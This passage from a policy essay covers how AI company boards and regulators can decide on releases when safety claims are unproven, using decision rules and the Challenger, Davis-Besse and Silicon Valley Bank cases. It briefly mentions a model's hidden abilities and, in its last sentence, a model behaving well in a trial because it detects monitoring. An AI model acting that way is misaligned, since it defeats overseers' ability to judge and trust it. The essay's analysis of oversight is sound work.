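The state of the science limits even excellent experts. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe. An expert director, like the developer's own researchers, can miss a model's hidden ability.

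For a company that builds such models, the case for expert directors is still stronger than the case against, provided that the board sets up its reporting lines first. Two experts are better than one because the other directors can learn from their disagreements. Finding independent experts will be harder. Christiano, for example, once led a research team at the company he now oversees and was a founding trustee at its main rival. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave very few people who could do the job.

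## Deciding what to do with an unproven claim

Even a board with expert members and good reporting lines will often finish a review without knowing whether a safety claim is true. The directors may have found a weakness, such as a test that was too short, but the claim may still be true, as METR concluded about a claim that Anthropic based on its staff survey. Finding a weakness therefore doesn't settle whether to hold the release. But a board that waits for proof of danger before holding a release will let some unsafe models through.

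The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the United States, the maker of a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. With a dietary supplement, the regulator generally has to show that the product is unsafe before removing it from sale. If the evidence on a drug and a supplement were equally inconclusive, shops could sell the supplement but not the drug.

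The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a board puts the chance that a claim is false at 6.6%. On that evidence, the release waits if the developer has to bring the figure below 2.5%, but goes ahead if critics have to raise it above 50%.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and cold made them stiffer and slower to seal. On the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past some of them. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

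NASA managers objected strongly to the contractor's recommendation not to launch, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The managers had a technical point, because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

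Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation not to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until several days later.

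The engineers could not have met that burden. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had held even on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, a former Thiokol program manager, still said it was "impossible to prove that it's unsafe".

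Under the usual burden of proof, NASA would have asked whether anyone had shown that the seals worked at 26°F. Nobody had, and a person with no engineering training could have found that out. But the officials who had the final say on the launch never learned of the dispute, because a manager below them chose not to tell them. The commission thought these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

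Before a review, an AI company's board can record what will happen if the evidence is inconclusive. If the review turns into an argument about whether the critics have proved the model dangerous, any director can point to that record.

### A rule for holding a release

A board that held every release until all doubt had gone would never release anything. It can decide how much doubt to accept by comparing the cost of a delay with the harm a false claim could do:

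hold the release if: chance that the claim is false > cost of delay ÷ loss if the claim is false

The rule follows from comparing average losses. If the model is released, the average loss is the chance that the claim is false times the loss if it is. Holding the model means accepting the loss from delay, whether the claim is true or false.

Suppose a delay costs $50 million and a false claim would lead to a loss of $2 billion. The board should then delay the release if the claim has more than a 2.5% chance of being false ($50 million divided by $2 billion). In the invented example from earlier sections, a claim that only management has approved has a 6.6% chance of being false, so the board should delay. If the claim has also passed a good independent test, the chance falls to 0.7%, and the board should release the model.

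The same figures show how much the independent test is worth. Without it, the board holds the release and pays $50 million. With it, the average cost is much lower:

| Test result | How often | What the board does | Contribution to the average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 89.4% | Releases the model | $13.1 million, from false claims that passed |
| Fail | 10.6% | Holds the release | $5.3 million |

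The total is $18.4 million, so the test saves about $32 million on average. A board could reasonably spend several million dollars on the test if it doesn't take long.

That value falls quickly as the false-pass rate rises. The test in the table passes 10% of false claims. If it passed 30%, it would be worth only about $6 million. Above roughly 35%, it would be worth nothing, because the doubt would still exceed 2.5% after a pass, so the board would hold the release whatever the result.

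### Where the rule strains

Directors rarely know the probability that a claim is false, but they only need to decide whether it is above or below the 2.5% threshold. They can ask whether at least 39 in 40 claims with this much support would turn out to be true. If their advisers' estimates of the probability that the claim is false range from 1% to 10%, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and another test is probably worth paying for.

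The rule also assumes that a delay prevents the whole loss. If the developer has only an even chance of finding and fixing the flaw during the delay, the line doubles to 5%. The assumption matters most for the largest harms. With a possible loss of $2 trillion, the line would be one in 40,000, and no existing test of an AI model could reduce doubt that far. A board following the rule would then hold the release forever. It would be more useful for the board to ask what the developer would learn during the delay.

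Some harm is irreversible. A board can release a model later if it holds it now, but a company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. If better evidence is coming, a board should therefore hold some releases even when its doubt is slightly below the level that would normally justify holding them.

The most serious problem is that the people who decide may not bear the loss. Suppose the company pays $200 million of the $2 billion and outsiders suffer the rest. Counting only its own share, the company would release the model whenever the chance of the loss was below 25%. It would therefore release at 6.6%, leaving outsiders with an average loss of about $118 million. A regulator would count the full $2 billion and hold the release. Directors who want to protect the public have to do the same, even though most of that loss will never appear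 in the company's accounts.

### Davis-Besse

In late 2000 and early 2001, operators of four American reactors found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. Some cracks ran around the nozzle. If one went all the way around, the nozzle could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most likely to have cracks to inspect by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002.

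The dates come from the official reports, mainly GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) and the NRC inspector general's 2002 inquiry, which Arora (2013) reproduces in *Davis-Besse*.

| Date | What the NRC knew | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August 2001 | Four reactors had cracked nozzles. | Asked for inspections by 31 December or a reason to wait |
| Mid-September | Its staff thought Davis-Besse failed four of five safety principles. | Continued talks with FirstEnergy |
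| 16–21 November | All six reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles. | Sent a draft shutdown order up to the commissioners |
| 29 November | FirstEnergy offered precautions and an earlier shutdown. | Agreed that the plant could run until 16 February |
| Early March 2002 | Workers had found a deep cavity in the lid. | Kept the plant closed until March 2004 |

Leaking coolant had corroded a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin steel liner, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. Workers found the hole by chance while repairing a nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

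The NRC's rules banned such leaks, but its officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse before they could close the plant for breaking the ban. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because getting proof required an inspection, and an inspection required a shutdown. Yet the other six plants were strong evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula, gives a seven in eight chance that the next plant will be like the previous six. The NRC itself had written to FirstEnergy that there was a "more than reasonable likelihood" of cracks.

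A cracked nozzle is less dangerous than one about to break off, and this distinction mattered at the meeting where the NRC made its decision. Steven Long, a risk analyst at the NRC, described the meeting in a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003). In a show of hands, he and two other technical reviewers supported the shutdown order, while the managers, who outnumbered them, opposed it. Everyone then agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to shoot out before 16 February. The inspector general later described this as agreement that there was "no significant safety concern", but Long said he had agreed only to the narrower statement.

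The NRC also relied on a calculation that put the added chance of reactor core damage over the seven extra weeks at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the level its own guidance suggested for temporarily relaxing a plant's safety requirements. The NRC (2004) replied to GAO that the risk had been consistent with another of its guidelines. But the estimate did not account for corrosion. According to Long, it also left out four of the 69 nozzles, including the one with the crack running around it and the two with cavities. He objected that officials were using unreliable models to make the inspection seem less urgent, even though they needed its results to improve those models.

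Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, defended the decision in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003) and called the criticism "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He denied that the NRC required absolute proof and said it would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion.

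He was right about the cracks, and blaming the staff for not knowing about the cavity would be unfair. But one reason to inspect is to find problems nobody has predicted. GAO's consultants also thought the NRC should have anticipated corrosion, because French plants had already reported it.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve denied this. GAO could not tell who was right, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting and had taken a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. A regulator can legitimately consider the cost of a delay, which is part of the decision rule. But it should write down the cost, the possible loss and the probability it used, so that someone else can check the decision.

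FirstEnergy's case for waiting depended partly on the process claim that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had been adequate. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors alleged that the company had claimed to inspect parts of the lid that its engineers could not inspect.

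The NRC might have found this out from its own staff. Its inspectors at the plant had seen that the lid had deposits of boric acid, which is dissolved in the cooling water, but they did not realize what the deposits meant or report them fully. Someone at headquarters could have called the plant in September 2001 and asked what the lid looked like at the last inspection.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw them quickly if the bank seemed to be in trouble.

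Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, wrote in April 2023 that the bank had failed its own stress tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. It had then changed its assumptions in ways that made its risks look smaller. In April 2022, for example, it began to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which reduced its measured exposure to rising interest rates even though it held the same bonds. During 2022 it also removed the *hedges* that would have protected it if rates rose, because it expected rates to fall.

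The directors were poorly placed to object. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that they lacked experience managing risk at a large bank, and that board committees did not sufficiently challenge the risk information managers gave them. Executives' bonuses did not depend on fixing weaknesses in risk management. Even without that experience, a director could have asked whether the bank had failed any of its own tests that year, and whether anyone had changed the tests since.

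The bank's supervisors noticed many of the problems but were slow to act on them, as the Federal Reserve's account of its own supervision shows.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021 | The bank had doubled in size since 2018. | Rated its ability to meet withdrawals "Strong" |
| 2 November 2021 | Its stress tests and emergency funding plan were weak. | Issued six findings but postponed its new ratings |
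| 31 May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective. | Issued three urgent findings |
| 17 August 2022 | The same weaknesses remained. | Downgraded the bank and planned an enforcement agreement |
| 1 December 2022 | Clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year, and its bonds had lost much of their value. | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| 10 March 2023 | Customers were trying to withdraw $100 billion. | California's regulator closed the bank. |

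By the end of 2022 the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity had lost $15.2 billion in value, almost as much as its entire capital of $15.5 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. The government estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 findings open against it, and the enforcement agreement was still a draft after nearly seven months. They had considered downgrading its governance rating in the fall of 2021, but decided they lacked enough support because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Many of the staff interviewed for the Federal Reserve's review said the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. No formal policy required the change, but staff felt pressure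 from senior officials to gather more evidence and reduce the burden on banks, and some delayed action or dropped it.

Earlier action might not have saved the bank, since an informal agreement would not have restored the value of its bonds. But in November 2021, when interest rates were still near zero, the bank could have sold many of those bonds at a much smaller loss. Supervisors could have avoided part of the delay by setting a default in advance, such as requiring a bank that fails its own stress test to stop buying long-term bonds until it passes the original version of the test.

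### What AI overseers can do

A company's board can hold back a release for any reason, and OpenAI's safety committee can delay one. Government overseers have narrower powers, and the White House Accord has no penalties. The table compares the main legal powers as of December 2026, including those in New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force.

| Law or agency | What developers must report | Largest penalty | Can it stop a release? |
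| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
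| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Nothing routinely, but it can demand documents and testimony | Usually none until a company breaks an earlier order | Only indirectly, through action against unfair or deceptive practices |

California's penalty is small compared with the cost of a delay. A company that would lose $50 million by waiting will not wait just to avoid a $1 million fine, although it may worry about its reputation. If the same company had yearly revenue of $20 billion, it could face a European fine of up to $600 million.

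The chance of being caught also matters. The Department of Justice said that FirstEnergy's penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. If a company expects to be caught only half the time, a penalty equal to its gain still leaves it better off on average.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. California could punish a developer that lied about its inspections, as FirstEnergy did, but not one that made an honest and reasonable mistake about what its model can do. Because a developer can publish its safety assessment on the day it releases a model, state officials may have no time to test the claims before the release.

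The EU AI Act places the burden of proof differently at each stage. The Commission can demand extra safeguards after an evaluation only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which puts most of the burden on the regulator. But it can demand information and evaluate a model without proof of danger, which in principle avoids the problem the NRC had at Davis-Besse.

The FTC is using older powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received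 similar demands. These demands do not show that either company did anything wrong, but they could uncover a false process claim, because the FTC can compare what a company told its customers with its internal records and its executives' sworn testimony.

### The case against strict defaults

A strict default causes many false alarms. In the invented example, a board that held all 915 claims management had approved would stop 60 false ones and delay 855 safe releases. Official inquiries make such defaults look better than they are, because nobody investigates the plants that kept running safely after a regulator allowed it. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If the NRC had demanded a shutdown over every doubt, the country would have lost a lot of electricity.

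The best response is to test more rather than lower the standard. With the independent test, the same board would delay only about 43 safe releases and stop 54 of the 60 false claims.

Delays also harm people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients who could have had a better diagnosis. The rule can include these losses. If they added $150 million to the company's $50 million, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the board should release the model at 6.6%. A developer that makes this argument should have to estimate the benefits and explain who would go without them, since almost any company can say that its product helps people.

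The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If a competitor will release a similar model next month anyway, holding this one may prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents a quarter of the harm, the line again rises to 10%. The argument is reasonable for a danger that all such models share, such as help with designing weapons. It is much weaker for a flaw in one company's product, such as a filter that is off for some users, because a rival's release doesn't make that flaw safer. If every developer reasons this way, they will all release models that each would rather have held. A regulator can prevent this by applying the same line to all of them, but only within its own territory.

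Overseers can often choose a staged release instead of holding the model or releasing it to everyone. Suppose a developer first offers its model to a small group of monitored customers. This costs $10 million in lost sales, exposes people to 5% of the possible loss, and reveals nine in ten false claims before the wider release. If there is a 6.6% chance that the safety claim is false, the average cost is about $33 million, compared with $50 million for holding the model. In this example, a staged release is better than a delay but worse than the independent test.

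The conditions have to reduce the risk, though, and those at Davis-Besse didn't. The NRC let the plant keep running partly because FirstEnergy promised to lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing" because such a small drop would barely slow the cracking over seven weeks. The NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

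An overseer who agrees to a conditional release should ask how each condition would reduce the harm if the claim were false, and check that the conditions are in place before the release. She should also set a date on which permission ends unless the developer has produced the missing evidence. Staged release doesn't work once a developer has published the model's weights, and it works poorly when a single early customer could cause a catastrophe or when a model behaves well in a small trial because it detects that it is being monitored.
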